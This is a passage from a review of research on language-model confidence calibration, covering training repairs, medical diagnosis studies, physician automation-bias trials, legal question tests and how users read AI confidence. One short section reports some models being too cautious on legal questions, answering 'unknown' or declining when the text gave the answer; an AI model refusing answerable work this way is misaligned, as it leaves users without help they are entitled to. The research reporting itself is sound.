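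Their repair uses the accuracy probe to predict a model's chance of solving each problem and then steers its stated confidence to match. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen. The useful information comes from the probe, so a researcher could report its prediction directly instead of steering the model to state it. The probe reads the activity before the model starts its answer, so it may mainly detect how hard a problem is for the model. That is useful, but it cannot reveal later mistakes in the model's working.

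### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, which uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out as p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, and it also rises with p, so the model gains from being accurate as well as from being honest. With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average and stating 90% earns −0.27.

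Even with a good reward, the model learns only from the confidence levels it happens to generate during training, as the same paper points out. If it outputs 95% almost every time, it will rarely receive the higher reward that 30% would have earned. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes another difficulty: improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to the network.

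Leng and colleagues tried a version that needs no answer key. They removed the stated confidence from an answer before the reward model scored it, and then calculated

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is the answer's score, m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. High confidence therefore earns a bonus on answers that score above average and a penalty on those that score below.

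Training used about 20,000 general prompts and testing used six question sets, so the results give some idea of how the method works on tasks it did not target. When Llama answered commonsense questions without written working, ECE was 0.05, compared with 0.17 after ordinary reward training, and accuracy was about the same. AUROC was 0.58 in both cases, so confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems without written working, Llama was right only about 10% of the time and ECE was still 0.80, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. The new reward had lowered Llama's confidence to a level that suited some question sets, but had not trained it to give low confidence on a task it could hardly do.

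### Training models to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy, and examined what the models learned. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model estimated the probability that its answer would be right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training.

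Before training, stated confidence correlated with accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from numbers the models wrote and the second from a probe trained along with the network. Some of the information may have been available to a probe before training.

The researchers then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. Consistency and accuracy diverge when a model has a firm misconception. If it gives 99% probability to one wrong option out of four, its accuracy on that question is below 1% but its consistency is about 95%.

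On medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the order reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The arithmetic test topics were much closer to the training topics than the medical ones were. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. At the level of individual questions, predictions were also closer to true accuracy when the question resembled the training data.

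Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned to detect how settled their own answers are, which works on any subject. They suggest that the models also learned which kinds of question they get wrong, which an outside observer could learn from the models' results. Only this second ability can reveal a firm misconception, and it doesn't extend far beyond familiar questions.

### A failed repair and its rescue

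Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to improve the confidence Gemma 3 4B states in words, and preregistered the method and success criterion. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of right answers set the question's target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma to give an answer followed by that confidence. To avoid teaching wrong answers, Cacioli trained only on the 1,107 questions where Gemma's most common answer was right.

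The repair failed. On new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by almost 8 points. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so Gemma could do well in training by giving 95% as its confidence every time.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control that shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question. Accuracy again fell by almost 8 points. It also fell when training included only questions Gemma usually got right, so wrong answers in the training data were probably not the main cause.

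The rescued model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%. Average confidence and accuracy were both about 50%, so measured overconfidence was close to zero, even though confidence was off by about 18 points at each level. On MMLU questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The result comes from one model and one training run, and needs a new preregistered test.

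Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own consistency, but they depend on how many answers were right, which requires an answer key. When Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%, whereas consistency alone would have given 95%. The training therefore gave Gemma information about its consistent errors that it could not have found by comparing its own answers.

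### Whether models hold usable information about their errors

A repair that lowers expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence on this question, because ECE does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Better discrimination on new questions is stronger evidence. Before any training, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia, while the spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer had an AUROC of 0.701. That spread is computed without an answer key, so Gemma had information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. A probe on its middle layers reached 0.837, but part of that may be because the probe learned from marked answers which questions Gemma finds hard.

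The training data for Gemma's first repair gave the model almost no reason to express doubt, so the repair's failure is not evidence that this information was missing. The failures that Yax and colleagues found are more informative, because their models had every incentive to predict their own accuracy and still could not recognise the wrong answers they consistently gave on unfamiliar subjects. A model that learned a falsehood from its training text may have no internal sign that distinguishes the falsehood from a fact. In that case, training the model to report its doubts more faithfully would not help with the falsehood, because the model would have no doubt about it.

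## Medical diagnosis

A doctor who consults a language model needs to know how far to trust its first diagnosis, and whether the model will revise that diagnosis sensibly when a test result comes back. Researchers have used exam questions and written cases to test both, and two randomised trials have examined how physicians respond to wrong advice. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that are small or at least a year old. Nobody appears to have published clinical confidence results for the leading models of late 2026.

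### Warnings and missing answers

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered every question under four prompts and stated its confidence. The first prompt had no warning, the second noted that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the third warned of ambiguous or partly missing information. The fourth added that the information might not support a definite diagnosis and asked for caution. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

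In the four middle columns, the first figure is accuracy and the second is average confidence, both in percent.

| Model | No warning | Mild | Stronger | Strongest | Confidence with right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 / 81 | 82 / 81 | 82 / 81 | 84 / 80 | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 91 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 / 90 | 72 / 89 | 70 / 89 | 68 / 86 | 87% | 37% |
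| Llama 3 8B | 75 / 91 | 77 / 93 | 76 / 90 | 75 / 90 | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 50 / 99 | 50 / 99 | 50 / 98 | 50 / 97 | 100% | 24% |

The warnings hardly affected accuracy, although the paper's abstract reports that it fell as uncertainty increased. They left the questions unchanged, so no clinical information was missing. A model has no reason to become less confident if its accuracy does not fall, and GPT-5's steady confidence of about 80% was close to its accuracy of about 83%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless treat the flat confidence of all five models as a failure to recognise uncertainty. The problem with the other four is that they were overconfident from the start, by about 13 to 49 points.

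The warnings may have helped a little. Wrong answers with high confidence fell from 18% to 13% of GPT-4o's answers, and from 25% to 16% of GPT-4o mini's. But average confidence fell by only 1 point for GPT-4o and 4 points for GPT-4o mini, so many of these answers may have only moved from just above the study's cut-off for high confidence to just below it.

When the right option was replaced with "insufficient information", all five models usually chose one of the remaining wrong options. But the question still contained everything needed to answer it, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. "None of the above" would have made a fairer test.

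Stated confidence is more informative here, because a model that finds no good option should report low confidence whichever letter it picks. When the right answer was removed, GPT-5's average confidence fell by 12 points. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. So although GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, it expressed more doubt. Llama and Mistral, both small models from 2024, became more confident instead.

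Llama's stated confidence also had little relation to its token probabilities, which averaged 28% for the chosen option. With four options, the most likely one must have at least 25%, so either Llama had almost no preference or the researchers measured the probabilities at the wrong point.

A doctor's list of possible diagnoses can also omit the right one, so this weakness could matter in practice. But GPT-5's 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy in this test isn't a measure of its overconfidence in a clinic, because every ordinary option was wrong by design.

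### Conflicting evidence about memory loss

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the clinical evidence given to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model read 45 invented cases of memory problems and chose between probable Alzheimer-type neurocognitive disorder (AT-NCD) and depression-related cognitive impairment (DRCI). Nazzal built the cases from features such as poor delayed recall, which favours AT-NCD, and low mood, which favours DRCI. Some cases included conflicting features, and others left out useful information, such as a relative's account of the patient's decline.

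Each cell of the table covers nine trials (three cases, each with three prompt wordings) and shows confidence followed by accuracy, both in percent. The balanced cases had no right answer.

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for AT-NCD | 85 / 100 | 81 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| Moderate for AT-NCD | 85 / 100 | 73 / 44 | 69 / 78 |
| Balanced | 70 / – | 71 / – | 64 / – |
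| Moderate for DRCI | 81 / 100 | 76 / 100 | 71 / 100 |
| Strong for DRCI | 85 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 75 / 100 |

Overall, the model was underconfident by 15 points, with 78.4% confidence and 93.5% accuracy. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.876). It reported 6 to 16 points less confidence when information was missing than in clear cases. Cases with missing information test sensitivity to missing information better than complete questions with a warning attached.

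The exception is the cell with moderate evidence for AT-NCD and conflicting features, where confidence averaged 72.8% but only four of nine answers (44.4%) were correct. Even if the nine trials were independent, a calibrated model with 73% confidence would do that badly about 7% of the time. The trials were not independent, because they came from only three cases, and this cell stood out only after Nazzal had the results for all the cells.

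The model made seven errors, all on AT-NCD cases that it attributed to depression, and none on the corresponding depression cases. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the model favours a diagnosis of depression than that it is overconfident whenever evidence conflicts. The balanced cases add a little support for overconfidence, because the model's confidence was 64% to 71% when it should have been near 50%, as the evidence favoured neither side. Together with the underconfidence on clear cases, this resembles the hard-easy effect. However, the model asked for more information in every balanced case.

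The answer key also comes from weights that Nazzal assigned to the features, not from patients whose diagnosis doctors had confirmed. A doctor might disagree with the key on some of the harder cases.

### How much a new finding should count

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess whether a student revises a diagnosis sensibly. For example, a woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The student then learns that one of her calves is swollen, and chooses a number from −2 (the clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. A swollen calf can be a sign of a clot in the leg, which could have travelled to the lung, so +1 or +2 would be sensible. If the student learned instead that she had her tonsils out as a child, the answer should be 0.

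Examiners score the answers against an expert panel's. Under the usual method, the panel's most popular answer earns full credit and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six experts chose +1, three chose +2 and one chose 0, these answers would earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17.

McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, published in the journal *NEJM AI*, gave ten models 750 such questions. They compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study for doctors, lists these scores:

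| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models did about as well as medical students on several of the tests, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. A score of 68% isn't as poor as it sounds, because experts disagree with one another. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for students, 71 for residents and 77 for specialists on an older test for cancer radiotherapy. That test used different questions, so its scores are only a guide to what a good score looks like.

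Three of the four reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model. Reasoning models chose the extreme answers too often and "underused the 0 response", according to the study as quoted in Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. About 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, and the models treated it as significant around 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. Without partial credit, a model would lose about 27 points out of 100 this way, so this mistake could explain much of the shortfall. Still, o3 had the highest score, so extended reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at this task.

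The test's wording may contribute. Asking how a finding changes a diagnosis implies that the finding matters, and ordinary exam questions rarely include irrelevant details. But the clinicians saw the same wording and did better.

McCoy and colleagues describe the pattern as overconfidence, although models taking the test estimate the direction and rough size of a change rather than give a probability. The models revise too much, which resembles Gemma 3's reaction to opposing advice. This also counts against the suggestion that models give too little weight to evidence they have to interpret themselves, since the questions did not tell them what the finding implied.

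Some of the apparent errors may be matters of judgement. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, wrote similar questions from 194 real emergency cases and had two emergency physicians answer them independently. The physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so a model that answers +2 where the panel preferred +1 has not clearly made a mistake. *ER-Reason* allows for this by penalising a one-step difference a quarter as much as a reversal from +2 to −2. A difference in judgement is a less plausible explanation when a model reacts strongly to a finding that most experts would ignore.

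A model can be much better at reaching a diagnosis than at revising one. Mehandru and colleagues cite a study in which o1-preview did better than physicians on published case puzzles that gave it the whole case at once. On the script concordance questions, it did worse than residents. Newer models diagnose somewhat better. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reported in 2026 that overall scores in its tests ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those scores measure the quality of the answers, so they don't show whether the models have also become less overconfident.

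### A simulated oral examination

In an oral examination, or viva voce, a medical student must ask for the information needed to make a diagnosis. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates this exam using published case reports. The model reads a short description, questions the patient and requests examination findings. It then gives provisional diagnoses with confidence figures, orders tests and makes its final diagnoses. In the table, a case counts as correct only if the model's first-choice diagnosis matched exactly.

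| Model | Right before tests | Right after tests | Right when given the whole case | Confidence before tests | Confidence after tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% | 45% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% | 38% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% | 33% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% | 49% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% | 29% | 47% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10% | 16% | 60% | 30% | 36% |

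Subtracting accuracy from confidence here would exaggerate overconfidence, because a model could name several diagnoses and many near misses were medically reasonable. The study also has a more lenient score, which is the confidence placed in exact or near matches minus the confidence placed in other diagnoses. This score rose for all six models after the tests (from 0.25 to 0.44 for o4-mini, for example), so the new information moved confidence in a useful direction overall.

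Larger changes in confidence, in either direction, were associated with larger improvements in diagnosis. Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were engaging with the new information. The correlation could also arise because some cases had more decisive test results than others, since a decisive result should both change confidence and reveal the diagnosis. It therefore doesn't show that making a model shift its confidence further would improve its diagnoses, and the script concordance results suggest that doing so could do harm.

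The models also tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether right or wrong, which Chiu and colleagues call a form of confirmation bias. Some of this rise is legitimate, because the martingale property applies to all of a model's provisional diagnoses, including those it later drops. The diagnoses it keeps are mostly those the tests supported, so average confidence in them should rise. But confidence should rise more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, and in most of the models the rise had little connection with accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick were partial exceptions.

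Every model did much better when it received the whole case at once, so the main weakness was gathering information. When the researchers had a language model classify the failures, it attributed 291 to settling on a diagnosis too early and 348 to poor initial hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini finished nearly 80% confident, whereas a well-calibrated model that had skipped an important question would remain unsure. The study ran each model only once, and all six date from 2025 or earlier.

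### Unanimous wrong answers

Some medical question-answering systems generate several answers and trust the result when they all agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often the result is wrong when eight answers from the same model, mainly Qwen3-8B, all agree.

| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
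| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

A user who took unanimity to mean near certainty would be overconfident by 13 points on MedQA and by 79 points on MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA is so hard that the model's overall accuracy on it was close to chance. These results fit Yax and colleagues' finding that models often fail to detect errors they make consistently.

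Wang and colleagues tried to expose these consistent errors with contrary evidence. They had the model write searches for documents that might contradict its answer, then answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt. The majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the original was wrong, and in 3% to 6% of cases where it was right. The content of the documents mattered, since an instruction to play devil's advocate alone changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

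A changed answer is still only weak evidence that the original was wrong. In a version with a neutral instruction, the documents led the model to change 12.0% of its wrong MedQA answers and 3.6% of its right ones. Since 100 of the 746 original answers were wrong, that comes to 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones. About a third of the changed answers had therefore been wrong, compared with 13% of all answers.

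The researchers combined this signal with a measure of whether the eight written explanations supported one another. On MedQA, answering only about 55% of the unanimous questions, those with the most trustworthy answers, reduced the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%. The method also guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The limit here was 15%, higher than the error rate from answering everything, so the guarantee adds little. Agreement among different models might be better evidence if they make different mistakes, but this experiment did not test that.

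### What wrong advice does to physicians' decisions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and judging their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. One group received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning.

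| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from −8.3 to −19.7, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in first-choice diagnosis. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it.

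The trial had no group without AI advice, so it shows that physicians make worse decisions with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better without the model. It also did not vary how confident the advice sounded, so it cannot establish how much of the harm came from unwarranted certainty. A wrong diagnosis labelled "55% likely" might have misled fewer physicians than one with no sign of doubt.

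The same team's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to answering that question. It gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light-coloured rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families. These physicians' reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

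This is good evidence that information about reliability can improve physicians' decisions, although the trial didn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the individual ratings. The benefit may be smaller outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. Those models might be much less likely to flag a mistake that ChatGPT-5.1 made without intervention, if all four models shared the misconception behind it.

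Without such help, people can find it hard to tell when to follow the advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably recognize whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

### From decisions to patients

Both trials measured decisions about written cases, so any harm to patients is an inference. For a patient to be harmed, the model must make a serious mistake, the doctor must accept it, and the resulting treatment or delay must make the patient worse off. The first trial provides evidence only about whether doctors accept the model's mistakes. In a hospital, a later test result, a colleague or a change in the patient's condition may reveal the mistake in time. A patient who consults a model directly may have none of these protections.

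The size of the effect also depends on how often the model is wrong. The trials put errors into the advice for half the cases, far more than a useful model should make. If the advice were wrong in 10% of cases and physicians reacted in the same way, the average reasoning score would fall by about 3 points instead of 14. Good advice in the other cases might offset that loss. However, physicians who rarely see an error may check less carefully, which would make each error more harmful.

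Evidence of an overall benefit is also limited. Mehandru and colleagues cite randomised trials in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians using conventional resources. Those trials used a much older model and also measured reasoning, not patients' health. According to The Gateway, McCoy's next step is to run clinical trials of whether AI improves patient outcomes.

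## Legal analysis

Prasad and Nguyen's warning about legal assistance is hypothetical, since the models in their debates gave no legal advice. It depends on three premises: models are overconfident on legal questions, they convey that confidence to users, and users then fail to check the answers.

### Errors without a measure of confidence

Most research on legal AI counts errors. The best-known early study is *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024). Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the study found general-purpose models hallucinated, or stated false information as fact, at least 58% of the time. Demir also cites a test in which commercial legal research tools, which search real documents before answering, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

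Error rates like these cannot show overconfidence without a measure of confidence, and a much larger recent test has the same problem. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to name the cases that American courts had cited in their opinions, without letting the models search. No model scored above 7 out of 100. On this and similar tasks, 20 of the 21 models named a specific case instead of abstaining in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers.

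These results show that models tend to guess, but do not measure their stated confidence. The prompt also told them to act as legal research experts and list the citations directly, which discouraged them from expressing doubt. Some cases marked wrong may have been relevant, because the scoring accepted only cases the court itself had cited. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the number of misleading answers but did not make the citations more accurate.

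### Confidence measured on legal questions

Demir measured stated confidence in a pilot study. American courts often follow a citation with a short note of the cited case's holding, which is what that court decided. The test removes the note and asks the model to choose the right holding from five. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right, and made it true in 1,670 of 5,314 questions by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case. This is a fairer test than replacing the right answer with "insufficient information", as the medical study did.

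The pilot used 1,000 questions and GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model. When none of the holdings was right, Luna chose one anyway 60% of the time, and its average confidence in these wrong choices was 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29.

Luna's confidence seems to have been a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In the main study, which did not ask for confidence, Luna answered 62% of questions correctly. Expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. So if the pilot's ECE covers the same kind of questions and its accuracy was similar, Luna's average confidence was at most about 91%. Its confidence in its wrong choices would then have been at least as high as in its answers overall. Demir could reduce the wrong choices by rejecting answers below 90% confidence, but does not report how many correct answers this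 would also have rejected.

Removing so many right answers also makes the gap between confidence and accuracy larger than it would be in an ordinary test. Luna got 78% of the original questions right. If its confidence on those questions were still 91%, it would be overconfident by about 13 points.

A model can also be overconfident when it answers "none of these". Before further training, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrongly gave that answer on 58% of the questions that included the right holding. Its overall accuracy was 44%, and its expected calibration error (ECE), based on token probabilities, was 0.50. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 94%. Training on 10,000 marked examples cut the ECE to 0.02.

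*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 Indian contract law disputes based on established cases, with names and dates removed. Each chatbot gave a verdict and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88% | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
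| Perplexity | 77% | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 68% | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

If a rating of 9.4 means 94%, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points, Perplexity by 11 and Meta AI by 23. ChatGPT's gap could be due to chance, since a chatbot with a 94% chance of being right on each question would make seven or more mistakes about 7% of the time. Meta AI's gap is much too large to be due to chance, and its ratings gave no warning of any of its mistakes.

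A rating out of ten is not necessarily a probability, and John and colleagues do not present their results as a formal measure of calibration. The prompt also told the chatbots to act as the equal of a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the chatbots' confidence.

The researchers suggest that the chatbots relied too much on old judgments and missed a 2018 change in the law. The three chatbots got seven, six and five out of ten on questions about that change. But each got only one more right on the ten questions about damages and contract terms, so this is weak evidence that they have particular trouble with new law. Meta AI was still clearly overconfident on one question. It treated as settled whether the change applied to existing contracts and rated its confidence 10 out of 10, although India's Supreme Court had withdrawn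 its ruling on that issue.

Some models are too cautious. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) asked models to confirm that one judgment had overruled another. Most too often answered "unknown" when the text clearly gave the answer, although GPT-5 did so in only 3 of 236 cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about statutes, GPT-4o declined to answer 13% of the time even when it had all the information, and only 1% of its answers were wrong. When information was missing, HyperClovaX-14B recognised this only 43% of the time. Like citation errors, these figures do not measure confidence, but they suggest that not all models answer legal questions too readily.

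Nobody appears to have published a large calibration study of the leading late-2026 models on legal questions. Michael and colleagues found large overconfidence in some models on law-school admission puzzles, but these are a poor substitute for legal questions because they test logic and require no legal knowledge.

### Revising a verdict

Lawyers also need to know whether a model revises its view of a case sensibly as evidence comes in. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had six models act as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one trial, Ann Griffiths accused George Gowens of tearing a banknote from her hand, then faced questions about whether she had been drunk.

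The researchers split the evidence in each trial across three rounds. In one version, the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, and in the other it came last. After each round, the model decided whether to convict.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final odds. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the accusation multiplies them by 4, and doubt about the witness halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1, or a 67% probability of guilt, whichever comes first. This holds even if the pieces of evidence overlap, because the total evidence is the same.

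The models updated in a roughly Bayesian way. In trials where the pieces of evidence were approximately independent, the larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with those calculated from Bayes' rule, and the smaller models' correlated more weakly. But all six models convicted more often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, even when they were told to follow Bayes' rule.

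Only the verdicts after the third round properly test this. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials when the strongest evidence of guilt came first and 22% when it came last, even when told to follow Bayes' rule. But it had seen different evidence in the two versions by then, so a large difference was reasonable. Conviction rates can also exaggerate a bias, because a small change in the probability of guilt can reverse the verdict in a close case.

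Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models give too little weight to later, weaker evidence that conflicts with their initial judgment. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the researchers' observation that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, since ignoring the weak evidence would have kept convictions high. Whatever its cause, the order effect is a failure of consistency, not overconfidence. A model's average confidence could match its accuracy even if the model gave too much weight to whichever side was presented first.

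### How confidence reaches the reader

Users cannot see token probabilities, and models rarely state their confidence unless asked, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 people in the United States do this. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

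With ordinary explanations, people's estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident in the answers. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the token probabilities.

Some of the excess confidence may come from the selection of questions. The researchers chose them to cover a wide range of token probabilities, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who expected a more typical mix of questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy. Selection does not explain why people distinguished right answers from wrong ones so poorly, when the token probabilities did this fairly well on the same questions.

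In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them identify the wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the token probability, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In these ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though generally still less well calibrated than the models. The participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right only 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

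The results support the premise that a model's confidence carries over to users, but they also show that users can be overconfident when the model is not. An ordinary explanation can persuade a reader even if the model's token probability is low. The experiment used old models and general questions, and a lawyer reading about a familiar area of law would probably be harder to persuade.

### Deferring to wrong advice

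*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people rely on AI when they should admit ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model that was almost always wrong about these details.

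In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers also offered some people 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, while in the other experiments, people had to request it.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, without AI | Right answers, with AI |
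|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no incentive | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, incentive | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no incentive | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, incentive | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no incentive | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, incentive | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without incentives, average confidence was 30% for people without AI, nearly equal to their average accuracy, and 76% for people with AI, about 66 percentage points above theirs. News coverage such as Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) combines these figures with the fall from 44% to 3% in "I don't know" answers, which comes from a different experiment.

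Incentives helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 points and reducing how often people requested the advice. They also raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI by about 6 points in experiments 3 and 4, but had no clear effect in experiment 2. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In experiment 2, people with AI and incentives answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, losing about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1 cent per question.

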